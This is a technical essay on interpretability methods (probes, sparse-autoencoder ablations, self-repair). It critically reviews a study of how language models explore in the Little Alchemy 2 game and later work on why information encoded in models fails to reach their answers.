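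Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, check edits with separate "validation" probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit. Completeness C measures how thoroughly the edit changed the target property, and selectivity S measures how well it left another property alone. Their overall score is

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores only 0.45. In tests of whether BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects, no method was reliable in every layer. Methods that switched the subject between singular and plural were far more reliable than methods that tried to erase the distinction. For the alchemy game, this suggests swapping the latent values of "human" and "alien" instead of setting both to zero.

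Even removing every latent in a group can have no overall effect if their individual effects cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared latents, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 latents and then fell to 10% at 126, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way. Researchers should therefore test groups of several sizes.

The result may also depend on which SAE is used. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from different random starting points on the same layers of image models, matched their features by direction, and removed each feature and its match in turn. In three settings, between 12% and 70% of the pairs had nearly the same effect on the model's output, compared with none when the matches were shuffled or when the second SAE had random directions. The figures may differ for language models, but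 if removing a feature in one SAE has no effect, it is worth repeating the test in another SAE.

An edit usually covers one layer and a few tokens, so it can miss redundant copies of a signal. Suppose a later layer uses the larger of two identical signals. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both does. In Demircan and colleagues' random-walk task, correlations with the prediction error recovered quickly in the layers after the ablation, even though accuracy fell. Later layers must have received another copy or enough information to compute the error again.

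Elazar and colleagues measured this kind of recovery in BERT. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they removed it from one of the later layers, probes lost 17 to 46 points.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also compensate for the edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and describes it as imperfect and noisy.

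Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is already present before the ablation. They gave four open models pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the true-or-false answer. Many later components normally pulled against those neurons. When the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, the opposition weakened in proportion, and then turned into support. They describe a later component's contribution as

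E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the neurons' signal, "own" is the component's contribution when that signal is neutral, and γ measures how the component responds to the signal. A component with a negative γ acts as a counterweight to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 followed this relation, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, which is evidence against the idea that the components switch on only after damage.

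Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the logit margin and its counterweight subtracts 1. Removing the neuron also removes the counterweight's effect, so the margin falls by 3. That drop correctly measures how much the choice depends on the neuron, but it understates the neuron's own contribution. With a strong enough counterweight, removing a neuron could have almost no effect even if its contribution were large.

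Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a neuron to zero is not a neutral edit. If v is the new value, the signal strength becomes

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements in a pair, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. Normally λ is 1, and at −1 the neuron has the value it would have on the other statement.

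Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron's value to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. On the false statement it gives λ = 2, which doubles the existing signal. So the edit pushes both answers towards "false". Something similar may explain why nearly all the flips in Tiwari and colleagues' study went from "True" to "False".

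Zero is a reasonable neutral value for an SAE latent that is usually off, but for a latent that tracks a graded quantity such as uncertainty, zero may mean "very low" rather than neutral. Swapping values between two matched options avoids this problem, because both values occur naturally and the researcher knows how large the change is.

### How much a null result rules out

Ablation is also a weak test when the quantity already has little effect on choices. If the regression weight on empowerment is near zero, an ablation that changes nothing only confirms the regression. Raising the latent for one option is more informative because it tests whether later layers can respond to the signal. If only an extreme value changes the choice, however, the model can respond to the signal but hardly uses it at normal strength.

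The measure of behaviour must be sensitive enough to detect small effects too. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared latents, no answers flipped on affirmative statements about classes of animals, but 14% flipped on the negated versions. The model's margins on the affirmative statements may have been too large for the edit to reverse. Measuring the change in the logit margin would reveal an effect that the flip rate misses. Sample size also limits the conclusion. If none of 600 choices changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

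### When an ablation breaks the model

An ablation can also disrupt the model so much that it gives invalid answers. A model that has to answer "True" or "False" might produce an unrelated word, and a model playing the alchemy game might name an element it doesn't have. Pan and colleagues faced this problem when they ablated latents in that game.

Such a collapse shows that the edit removed something the model needed, but it doesn't identify what. Removing a latent that helps the model follow the list of elements or the required format could cause the same collapse as removing one that represents uncertainty. A latent may also correlate with uncertainty because it tracks the length of the list, in which case removing it would disrupt the model's play for reasons unrelated to exploration.

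Tiwari and colleagues therefore interpret an ablation only if the model still gives valid answers. They call the share of valid answers "coherence", and it stayed at 100% in their main tests. They also measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p and q are the probabilities before and after the edit. Removing the shared latents gave an average of 0.11, on a scale where zero means no change. For comparison, moving a two-way choice from 50–50 to 73–27 gives about 0.12.

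The size of an edit can explain a collapse but doesn't reliably predict its effect on choices. The 16 latents most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice as much as the shared set, yet removing them flipped half as many answers. A control that makes a random edit of the same size would show whether any edit that large is harmful. Matching only the number of latents, as many studies do, is a weaker control because some latents are much more active than others.

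An ablation can damage the model's play even if its answers remain valid, because a player that chooses at random among its available elements will always make legal moves. Researchers can detect this damage by repeating the regression on the edited model's choices. If the ablation removed only empowerment, the weight on empowerment should fall while the weights on uncertainty and recent use stay about the same. If all the weights shrink together, the model is just choosing more erratically.

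Reducing a latent gradually, such as by a quarter, then a half, then three quarters, also helps. If the model uses the quantity, its choices should begin to shift in the predicted direction while its answers are still valid. If its choices stay the same until its answers suddenly become invalid, that failure is poor evidence that the model was using the quantity.

As another control, Elazar and colleagues removed a property, then supplied its correct value as extra input and retrained BERT's output layer. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, slightly above the original, so the missing property could account for the accuracy lost in the ablation. For grammatical relation, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which means the ablation had also removed other useful information. Because retraining can itself improve accuracy, incomplete recovery is stronger evidence that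 an ablation removed too much than full recovery is that it removed only the intended property.

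## A complete test: uncertainty and empowerment in a discovery game

The study of Little Alchemy 2, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, combined all of these steps. Pan and colleagues measured how much uncertainty and empowerment affected language models' choices, searched one model's activations for both quantities, and then removed the latents they had found. They concluded that the model represents empowerment but decides too early to use it. Their measurements of behaviour are much better supported than that explanation.

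### The players and their scores

On each trial, the model had to name two elements from its inventory (the elements it had so far), joined by a plus sign. Only 3,452 of the game's 259,560 combinations work, and the chance of success falls as the inventory grows.

Pan and colleagues compared the models' games with those of the people Brändle and colleagues had studied. About 90% of these people stopped before 500 trials, so each model got 500. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models played five games at each sampling temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). OpenAI's o1 played only at 1, because users can't change its temperature. The second version of the paper adds DeepSeek-R1, which, like o1, is a reasoning model, trained to reason at length in writing before it answers.

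| Player | Elements found in 500 trials (average) | Combinations that many elements allow | Trials that must be repeats or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 45 | at least 455 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 325 | at least 175 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 630 | – |
| People | 42 | 903 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 3,655 | – |
| o1 | 177 | 15,753 | – |

The two reasoning models did significantly better than people, and the other three did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1's lead was the least certain of these differences, with a p-value of about 0.027.

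The last two columns follow from counting. A game that ends with nine elements allows at most 45 combinations, so over 90% of the 8B model's trials must have repeated earlier combinations or named elements it didn't have. (If the averages leave out the four starting elements, at least 409 trials were still repeats or invalid.) A player who avoided repeats would have found more elements. The smaller models therefore scored low partly because they failed to use the history in the prompt, which is a more basic problem than ignoring empowerment.

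Pan and colleagues' breakdown of the trials is consistent with this. o1 made fewer repeats than the other models, and more of its new combinations worked. DeepSeek-R1 also made few repeats, but more of its new combinations failed than people's or o1's.

### What drove the choices

Most models' regression weights on empowerment were near zero. o1's weight on empowerment was higher than people's, and its weight on uncertainty was the highest of all. The paper plots these weights without listing their values. For DeepSeek-R1, the second-best player, the appendix describes the weights on both quantities as "stronger/weaker", apparently an unfilled placeholder, so readers can't tell from the text which word applies.

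Higher temperatures improved the scores moderately, and all three models with adjustable temperatures scored best at a temperature of 1. The weight on uncertainty rose by 2.9 for each unit of temperature (z = 7.4). The weight on empowerment rose by only 0.2, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with no effect. Pan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that higher temperatures make the models rely more on uncertainty-driven strategies.

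Less repetition would produce the same pattern. Temperature divides the logits, so it should also divide any weight that comes from a fixed preference. Suppose a model's habit of reusing familiar elements gives it a weight of −1 on uncertainty at temperature 1. At 0.3 the weight would be −1/0.3, or −3.3. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 would then raise the weight by 2.3, close to the 2.0 implied by the reported slope. If the model were really attracted to uncertain elements, with a weight of 1 at temperature 1, the weight would instead fall from 3.3 to 1 over this range. The calculation is rough, because a model that plays more randomly also builds up a different history, which affects its later choices. But a weight that rises with temperature is weak evidence of a strategy, and the models' behaviour suggests a simpler explanation, since at higher temperatures they repeated fewer failed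 combinations and tried more new ones, most of which didn't work.

Repeated combinations also make the weight on empowerment harder to interpret. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, repeating a combination that has already worked leaves its elements' empowerment unchanged, so a model can keep choosing a high-empowerment element in combinations that can't produce anything new. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for its simulated players of the same game. A combination has zero empowerment if the player knows that it fails or already owns its result, so every repeat has zero empowerment. A regression restricted to untried combinations would then separate forgetting what one has tried from choosing poorly among what is left, which the published weights mix together.

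Even so, the main behavioural finding is fairly solid for the models tested. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B found fewer elements than people and showed little sign of preferring elements that lead to many others. Pan and colleagues used SAEs to investigate whether the models lacked information about which elements do so or ignored it.

### The search inside Llama

They searched every layer for the latents that best tracked uncertainty and empowerment, judged by correlation, and the model's choices, judged by logistic-regression weight. The peaks were in these layers:

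| Model | Uncertainty | Choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | 2 (r = 0.73) | 1 (weight 1.08) | 72 (r = 0.55) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Pan and colleagues describe layer 72 as a middle layer, although it is 90% of the way through the network. Their explanation is that uncertainty and choice peak in the first layers and empowerment near the end, so the model may choose an element before it has processed how much that element could lead to. They call this thinking "too fast" and suspect that generating text one token at a time encourages it, though they write that the underlying cause is unclear.

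The correlation of 0.55 may not be above chance. The paper reports no shuffled baseline, and by the calculation used earlier for 35 elements, the best of 8,192 unrelated latents would reach 0.55 by chance if the data contained about 43 distinct elements. Picking the best of 80 layers as well raises that number to at most about 67. Llama 3.1 70B found 25 elements per game. The total across games was probably higher, since different games will have turned up different elements, but the paper doesn't give it.

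The SAEs also add to the doubt, because they were small and had a tiny sparsity weight, so their latents may be hardly cleaner than the raw activation. Pan and colleagues tuned these settings partly for good reconstruction, which an SAE can achieve long before its latents are stable. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but at that point the directions in two SAEs matched no better than random ones. The match kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. Liu found the same lag in three language models of up to 410 million parameters. With a second set of SAEs for Llama, the best latent for empowerment might therefore be in a different layer, or there might be no clear peak.

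The 0.73 for uncertainty is too high to be the same kind of luck, because uncertainty changes as the model plays, which provides more independent data. But something simpler than uncertainty could explain it. The paper lists the parts of the prompt as rules, inventory and history. If the prompt follows that order and the researchers recorded activations at the names in the inventory, those activations can't contain a count of past uses, because the history comes later.

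A latent could still correlate with uncertainty because it encodes an element's identity or its place in the list. At trial 100, a starting element that the model has used 30 times has an uncertainty of 0.39, while one it has just discovered and never used has 2.15. If the inventory lists elements in order of discovery, a latent that marks elements near the start of the list would track uncertainty quite well without encoding how often each was used. That information is available in the very first layers, where the peak is. If the activations came from later in the prompt, the latent could reflect a real count of uses, though layer 2 would be early for a count that spans hundreds of trials.

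### Whether the decision comes first

The early peak for choice has several explanations that don't involve a decision, one of which is the scale of the latents. A logistic weight is the effect of one unit of the latent, so its size depends on how large the latent's values are. If one latent ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, and both predict the choice equally well, the first has ten times the weight. Activations can be far larger in late layers than in early ones, and the paper doesn't describe standardising the latents. Without that step, the largest weight would tend to appear in an early layer even if the choice were equally predictable from every layer. The other two peaks come from correlations, which don't depend on scale, so the peak for choice isn't comparable with them.

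Habit would also make choices predictable from layer 1. If the model keeps choosing "water" and "fire", any latent that activates on those words gets a large weight. The latent then predicts the choice because the model's preferences are stable, which doesn't show when the model computes them.

There is also a structural reason to doubt that the model makes its decision at the elements' own tokens. Choosing an element means comparing it with the others, but the activation at "fire" in the inventory can't contain information about the elements listed after it. The model can compare all the elements only at a later token, once it has read the whole list, and the final token, which produces the answer, goes through all 80 layers itself. The peaks were measured at the elements' tokens, so they don't show at which layer the model settles on an answer at the final token, which is what "too early"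 would have to refer to.

The peak for empowerment is also a poor guide to timing. A curve that stayed at 0.50 from layer 10 until it rose to 0.55 at layer 72 would have the same peak, though most of its rise would have come much earlier.

Results from the smaller, 8B model give the explanation limited support. The peaks come in the right order, with uncertainty first and empowerment last. But choice peaks eight layers after uncertainty and seven before empowerment, whereas in the 70B model it coincides with uncertainty. If the choice peak marked where each model decides, the 8B model would decide at 47% of its depth and the 70B model at about 1%. The peaks seem at least as likely to be an artefact of scale or habit as to reflect such a large difference between two models of the same family.

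Part of the timing idea makes sense. If information first appears at an element's token in layer 72, it can reach the final token only through attention in the last eight layers, which leaves little computation to combine it with everything else. That would be a reason to expect weak use of empowerment. But the argument requires showing that the information is missing before layer 72, and a search for the single best latent can't show that.

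### Removing and strengthening the latents

To test whether Llama 3.1 70B used each quantity in its decisions, Pan and colleagues set the best latent for that quantity to zero while the model played. When they zeroed the empowerment latent, the weight on empowerment became even smaller, though it was already near zero. They conclude that this latent controls the model's use of empowerment.

If the effect is real, it contradicts the strict version of their explanation. A change at layer 72 can affect the answer only through later layers, so if the model had already decided by then, removing the latent would have changed nothing. The result fits better with a model that uses empowerment slightly, but too little to compete with whatever else drives its choices. In the earlier table of four combinations, this would be "encoded and used", though only weakly used.

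The effect might also not be real. The paper reports no control that removes an unrelated latent of similar strength, though Demircan and colleagues ran a limited control of this kind. If the edit replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction alone could have changed the model's play. In the 8B model, removing the empowerment latent barely changed the regression weights and lowered the score only slightly. The smaller model may not use empowerment, the latent may have been the wrong one, or a game with about nine elements may be too small to reveal a preference.

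Removing the uncertainty latent from the 70B model had a much larger effect. Most trials became invalid, leaving too few valid ones for a regression. Pan and colleagues infer that the early representation of uncertainty is fundamental to understanding the task and its history. But losing track of the list of elements would cause the same failure, and list position could also explain the latent's correlation. The two ablations also differ in more than the quantity they target, because an edit at layer 2 disturbs the input to 78 further layers, while an edit at layer 72 disturbs the input to only eight.

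In the 8B model, where the uncertainty latent is in layer 7, enough valid trials remained to run the regression. The weight on uncertainty fell substantially, and the score fell too. This is the study's best causal evidence because the weight on the targeted quantity moved as predicted, but it doesn't distinguish uncertainty from familiarity or list position, which would shift the same weight.

Pan and colleagues also tried to improve play by changing the latents' strength, but no setting helped. For uncertainty, they used factors of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 2, and even small adjustments severely impaired play. For empowerment, a factor of 1.5 left the score near its original level and the other values lowered it. The researchers suggest that the way current language models are built may prevent them from doing this kind of open-ended exploration.

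That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. If the factor multiplies the latent's value, a factor of 1 leaves the latent unchanged, so any loss of performance at 1 must come from the SAE's reconstruction. The caption to the uncertainty chart describes damage that grows as the factor increases from 0 to 2. If the factor is a multiplier, performance should instead recover as it approaches 1, so either the factor means something else or the reconstruction caused much of the harm. Comparing the score at 1 with the unedited model's score would settle this. A second problem is that multiplying the empowerment latent strengthens it for every element at once. To make the model favour "human" over "alien", the edit has to increase the difference between them, and raising both may not increase it much if the latent also carries other information.

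The attempt to improve play by prompting is similarly inconclusive. Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect on past attempts and look for elements that open up new possibilities. It averaged 43 elements, slightly above the human average, but they report no significant improvement (t = −1.17, p = 0.304). These values are consistent with a test on about five games. If the test compared this average with the 35 elements of the main runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −11 to 27 elements. A test on so few games could have missed a gain large enough to matter.

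### Reasoning models and later games

The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also supports the idea that ordinary models think too fast. Pan and colleagues sorted the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote in the first 150 trials into seven kinds of step, such as checking the inventory, reviewing past trials and predicting an outcome. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more and used all seven. It alternated between analysing combinations and reviewing past trials, while GPT-4o moved quickly to a choice.

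This is good evidence that longer reasoning helps in the game, but it doesn't show whether empowerment comes too late within a single pass through the model's layers. Writing more tokens gives the model more passes, and Pan and colleagues didn't train SAEs on either reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 might do better because its written reasoning makes empowerment available earlier, or just because reviewing past trials stops it from repeating failures. One of the paper's examples favours the second possibility. At trial 200, with 48 elements found, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning considered combinations with "continent", which the researchers mark as more empowering. It then chose "city" and "water" instead because it hadn't tried them together and expected a port or harbour.

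Later work on a related game gives the reasoning explanation mixed support. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people. Players chose which of six potions to brew and had to discover its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Some potions shared hidden structure, so learning one recipe could help with another. After 144 free-choice trials, players took a surprise test on all the recipes.

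People got 40% of their brews right during learning and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during learning but dropped sharply in the test, because they had kept brewing familiar potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more broadly and was nearly perfect on the potions it had been able to practise. When Molinaro and colleagues had three of the models reason step by step, success rates rose and the drop in the test shrank somewhat. GPT-5 got better at making the potions it chose, but its choices stayed largely the same. The pattern also held when invented words replaced the names of the potions and ingredients, so it didn't depend on prior knowledge of alchemy.

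The 2025 scores come from an earlier generation of models. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game called PrimordialSoup, in which an agent discovers reaction recipes and plans how to make substances on a limited budget. In every trial, GPT-6 Astra's best score over five episodes equalled that of the best human player. It took three episodes to reach that score, while the human reached it in the first, and it averaged 85.8 over the episodes against the human's 100. Other models' average best scores varied widely, with 89 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent program used to run the model may also affect the score. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82 with one program and 72 with another, although its results with the first varied a lot between trials.

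Scores like these show that newer agents can discover recipes well, but they don't show what guides the agents' choices. *Reason to Play* (2026) gives more evidence about the models' internals by comparing frontier reasoning models with people learning games, in both behaviour and brain activity. It finds that the match with brain activity reflects how the models represent the state of the game, not their later planning. This is a reminder that representing a game well and making good decisions in it are separable, even in strong models.

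Researchers have mostly used Little Alchemy 2 for other purposes. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) had models play it together before Pan and colleagues' study, and Colas and colleagues used groups of Gemini 3.0 Flash agents to test rules for sharing discoveries. Neither study repeats the search for empowerment inside a model, so the SAE result still comes from two Llama models from 2024.

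### Runs that would decide the matter

The behavioural result holds, with the qualification about repeats. The SAE result is a lead worth following up. It suggests that Llama 3.1 70B may encode something related to empowerment and may use it a little. The study has no direct evidence for the hypothesis that the model decides before processing empowerment.

The researchers could easily collect most of the missing evidence because they control the prompt. Instead of waiting for Llama to discover elements, they could give it inventories from human games, or build inventories that together cover all 720 elements. With 720 distinct elements, the strongest correlation expected by chance in a layer drops to about 0.14, so a real correlation of 0.55 would stand out clearly. Repeating the search with held-out elements, several SAEs per layer and a linear probe on the raw activations would show whether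 the peak at layer 72 comes from the model or from one particular set of SAEs. The probe would also show how early empowerment becomes readable.

Larger inventories would improve the behavioural measurement too. A model that starts with 100 elements has thousands of untried combinations to choose from, with a wide range of empowerment. If its weight on empowerment stays near zero there, a lack of opportunity can't be the reason. Asking the same model directly which of two elements leads to more discoveries would test whether it has the knowledge at all. In the alchemy game in *Connect the Dots* (2026), the prompt tells the model that what it learns may help it solve similar tasks later. Adding a line like that to Little Alchemy 2 would test whether models ignore empowerment simply because nothing in the prompt gives them a reason to value it.

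To test the timing, researchers could take two prompts with the same inventory but different histories, on which the model picks different elements, and copy the final token's activation from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying at early layers should leave the original pick unchanged. From some layer onwards, copying will switch it to the other run's pick, which shows that the final token carries the decision by that layer. If the switch comes at layer 30 and no probe can read empowerment from any token before layer 60, Pan and colleagues' explanation would look right. If probes can read empowerment by layer 20, it is available before the decision, and the cause must be something else.

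The best test of whether the model uses the empowerment latent would be to swap its values between two available elements, with the controls described earlier. If the logit margin shifted towards the element that received the higher value, and the model's answers stayed valid, that would be much stronger evidence of weak use than a drop in a weight that was already near zero.

A natural way to find out what reasoning changes is to compare Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, since SAEs already exist for both families. If the second model plays better, the same probes and swaps could show whether it encodes empowerment more strongly, encodes it earlier, or has the same signal but gives it more weight. Running the second model with its written reasoning cut short would separate the effects of the training from those of the extra tokens.

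## Where encoded information fails to reach the decision

Pan and colleagues suspected that Llama computes empowerment too late to use it. Information can also fail to reach the decision at other points in the model, and four studies from 2026 looked for those points in other decision tasks. All four used linear probes rather than SAEs, though one used a small neural network for one of its three quantities.

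The last steps before the answer are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to work backwards from there.

| Where the information drops out | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| At the answer | The logit margin ranks the cases correctly, but the answers don't follow the ranking |
| Between the final activation and the logits | A decoder can read the quantity from the final token's activation but not from the logits |
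| Between the belief and the choice | The final activation shows the quantity, but not which option it favours |
| On the way to the final token | A probe can read the quantity at an earlier token but not at the final one |

The same model can lose information at several of these points.

### At the answer

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, could judge if a conclusion followed from the premises of a logical argument. The model answered YES to every question, though only half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half each differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". A linear probe on the model's activations separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures the probe hadn't been trained on. This was only modestly above the 0.887 achieved by the model's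 logit margin, so someone with access to the output scores but not the hidden layers could have found most of this knowledge.

The margin is

m = u · h

where h is the final activation after normalisation, and u is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were about 1.7 standard deviations apart, but the overall average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, enough to make every margin positive.

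The effect of adding worked examples to the prompt is good evidence that the threshold was the main problem. Four examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). Further tests on five models varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied much less.

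Other failures at this stage need different fixes. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion was valid and "A" if it wasn't, the margin of the larger Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model had ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions backwards, and changing the threshold can't correct that. Qwen3-8B scored 94% when the researchers restricted it to YES or NO, but only 85% when it responded freely, because 113 of its 1,200 free responses contained neither word.

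The paper compares the probe with the margin to tell a bad threshold from a deeper fault. If the margin ranks the cases well but the answers are useless, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the output doesn't use the direction that carries the information. If neither does, there is no linearly readable information to recover. The last result occurred when Qwen3-0.6B had to check where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, so the method doesn't find hidden knowledge in every task.

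The probe's score of 0.964 overstates how well the model checks logic. A probe still reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusions without their premises, so much of the signal reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds. Some false conclusions only swapped the roles of two things in a true one, which leaves fewer clues in the sentence itself. For these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model was therefore checking the logic to some extent, at least in those cases.

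An SAE could help explain where the 4.6 comes from. If it rebuilds the normalised final activation, the margin splits into one contribution per latent:

m = Σᵢ fᵢ (u · dᵢ) + u · b_dec + u · e

where e is the reconstruction error. Suppose one latent adds 1 to the margin for valid conclusions, another subtracts 1 for invalid ones, and a third adds 3 for every question. The margins are then 4 and 2, and the model always answers YES. A probe for validity would mostly ignore the third latent because it doesn't distinguish the two groups. The SAE would show its contribution, and comparing prompts might show which wording activates it.

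### Between the final activation and the logits

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains how a probe can separate cases that the margin fails to rank. The probe learns its direction from the correct labels, while the model's choice between two answers depends only on the direction u. If the activations for the two cases differ only at right angles to u, the probe can separate them perfectly even though the margin is the same for both.

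The paper found a mismatch of this kind early in the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model. After 1,000 training steps, the model chose the verb form that agreed with the subject 80% of the time. Replacing its output matrix with the one from the end of training raised this to 92.5%, although the gain depended on the coordinate frame of the later matrix. Some of the information needed to choose the verb form was therefore in the activations before the model's own output matrix could use it.

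A probe's success on trials the model got wrong is weaker evidence of a mismatch between what the model encodes and what it decides. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* trained a linear probe on trials where the model had picked a wrong candidate. The probe found the right candidate from the last layer 73.9% of the time, or 37 times the chance rate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly argues that models can encode causal direction in the state passed to their output matrix but fail to express it in their Yes/No answers.

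Neither pattern alone shows that the information failed to reach the logits. In the toy example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a probe would be right on every error, although the logits contain the same information. The better comparison is between two decoders, one trained on the final activation h and the other on the logits S of the candidate answers. The information that drops out between them is

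I(Z; h | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the right answer. If the decoder for h has a consistently lower log loss, and neither decoder is short of data or capacity, then some information was lost on the way to the logits.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for a mismatch of directions in a model's decision whether to use a tool. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools. If it failed at least once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the factual questions, and recorded whether the model used it. The model's decision did not match its need for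 a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

The necessity label is noisy for borderline questions. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked well, especially on arithmetic. The two probes' directions partly agreed in some middle layers, but were close to perpendicular in the late layers at the final token. In a follow-up with Llama 3.1 70B, their cosine similarity at the last layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.011 or a little less, so these values are nearly what unrelated directions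 would give.

Perpendicular directions don't establish why models recognise that they need a tool and still don't call it, although Cheng and colleagues take them as the reason. In their data on arithmetic, whether a model needed a tool was almost unrelated to whether it called one, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.22 in the four smaller models. Probes trained on nearly unrelated labels tend to learn nearly unrelated directions, whatever caused the mismatch between the labels.

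Perpendicular probes can also give almost the same reading. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, x with a variance of 100 and y with a variance of 1. If one probe reads x + y and the other reads x − y, their directions are perpendicular, yet their readings correlate at 0.98. Correlating the two probes' readings, or comparing the necessity probe with the model's logit margin for calling a tool, would be more informative than measuring the angle between the probes.

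Cheng and colleagues' test on new questions is better evidence. They forced two of the models to call a tool whenever the necessity probe indicated that one was needed, and to answer directly otherwise, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. The third column below comes from their counts for the full datasets and shows what would happen if the model never called a tool.

| Model and task | Mismatch in the model's own decisions | Mismatch if it never called a tool | Mismatch when following the probe |
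|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 38% | 41% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 29% | 28% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30% | 26% | 20% |

Llama's arithmetic result is the most convincing. Its decisions were wrong on 38% of problems and the probe was wrong on only 15%, so the probe was right where Llama's decision was wrong on at least 23% of problems. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, never using the calculator would achieve most of the same improvement. Nearly all of that model's mismatches were unnecessary calls, which may not be mistakes. If calling a calculator has no penalty, a model might reasonably use it for a problem it could probably solve alone.

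These results don't show whether the information fails to reach the logits, or reaches them but the threshold for calling a tool is badly set. Qwen3-8B's many unnecessary tool calls could come from an offset like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B always answer YES. Cheng and colleagues calculated the model's probability of calling a tool on each question. The AUROC of that probability as a predictor of whether the tool was needed would help separate the two explanations, since a high value would point to the threshold.

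They also skipped the most direct causal test, which is to push the activation along the necessity direction and measure whether tool calls change. Their reason was that no output directly shows the model's own assessment of necessity, but this test doesn't require such an output. They did push along the tool-call direction, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the mismatched decisions and so shows that the model uses that direction.

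An SAE could show what information the necessity probe uses. Long expressions and large numbers make arithmetic harder, so a probe could predict necessity from those features even if the model had no estimate of its own ability. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of arithmetic problems is visible in their surface form, and the probe did worse on factual questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, it passed their threshold for moderate performance at 86% of the layers and tokens tested on arithmetic, but only 40% on factual questions. Breaking the probe into SAE latents would help separate features of the expression from anything that tracks the model's own chance of failing.

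### Between the belief and the choice

A model may also need to combine the encoded information with its goal. Sobotka and colleagues studied this step in repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent that played A with a fixed probability. From Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, they used linear probes to decode an estimate of that probability. Then they calculated the best response to it, which is the action a with the highest expected payoff:

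Σ_a′ b(a′) u(a, a′)

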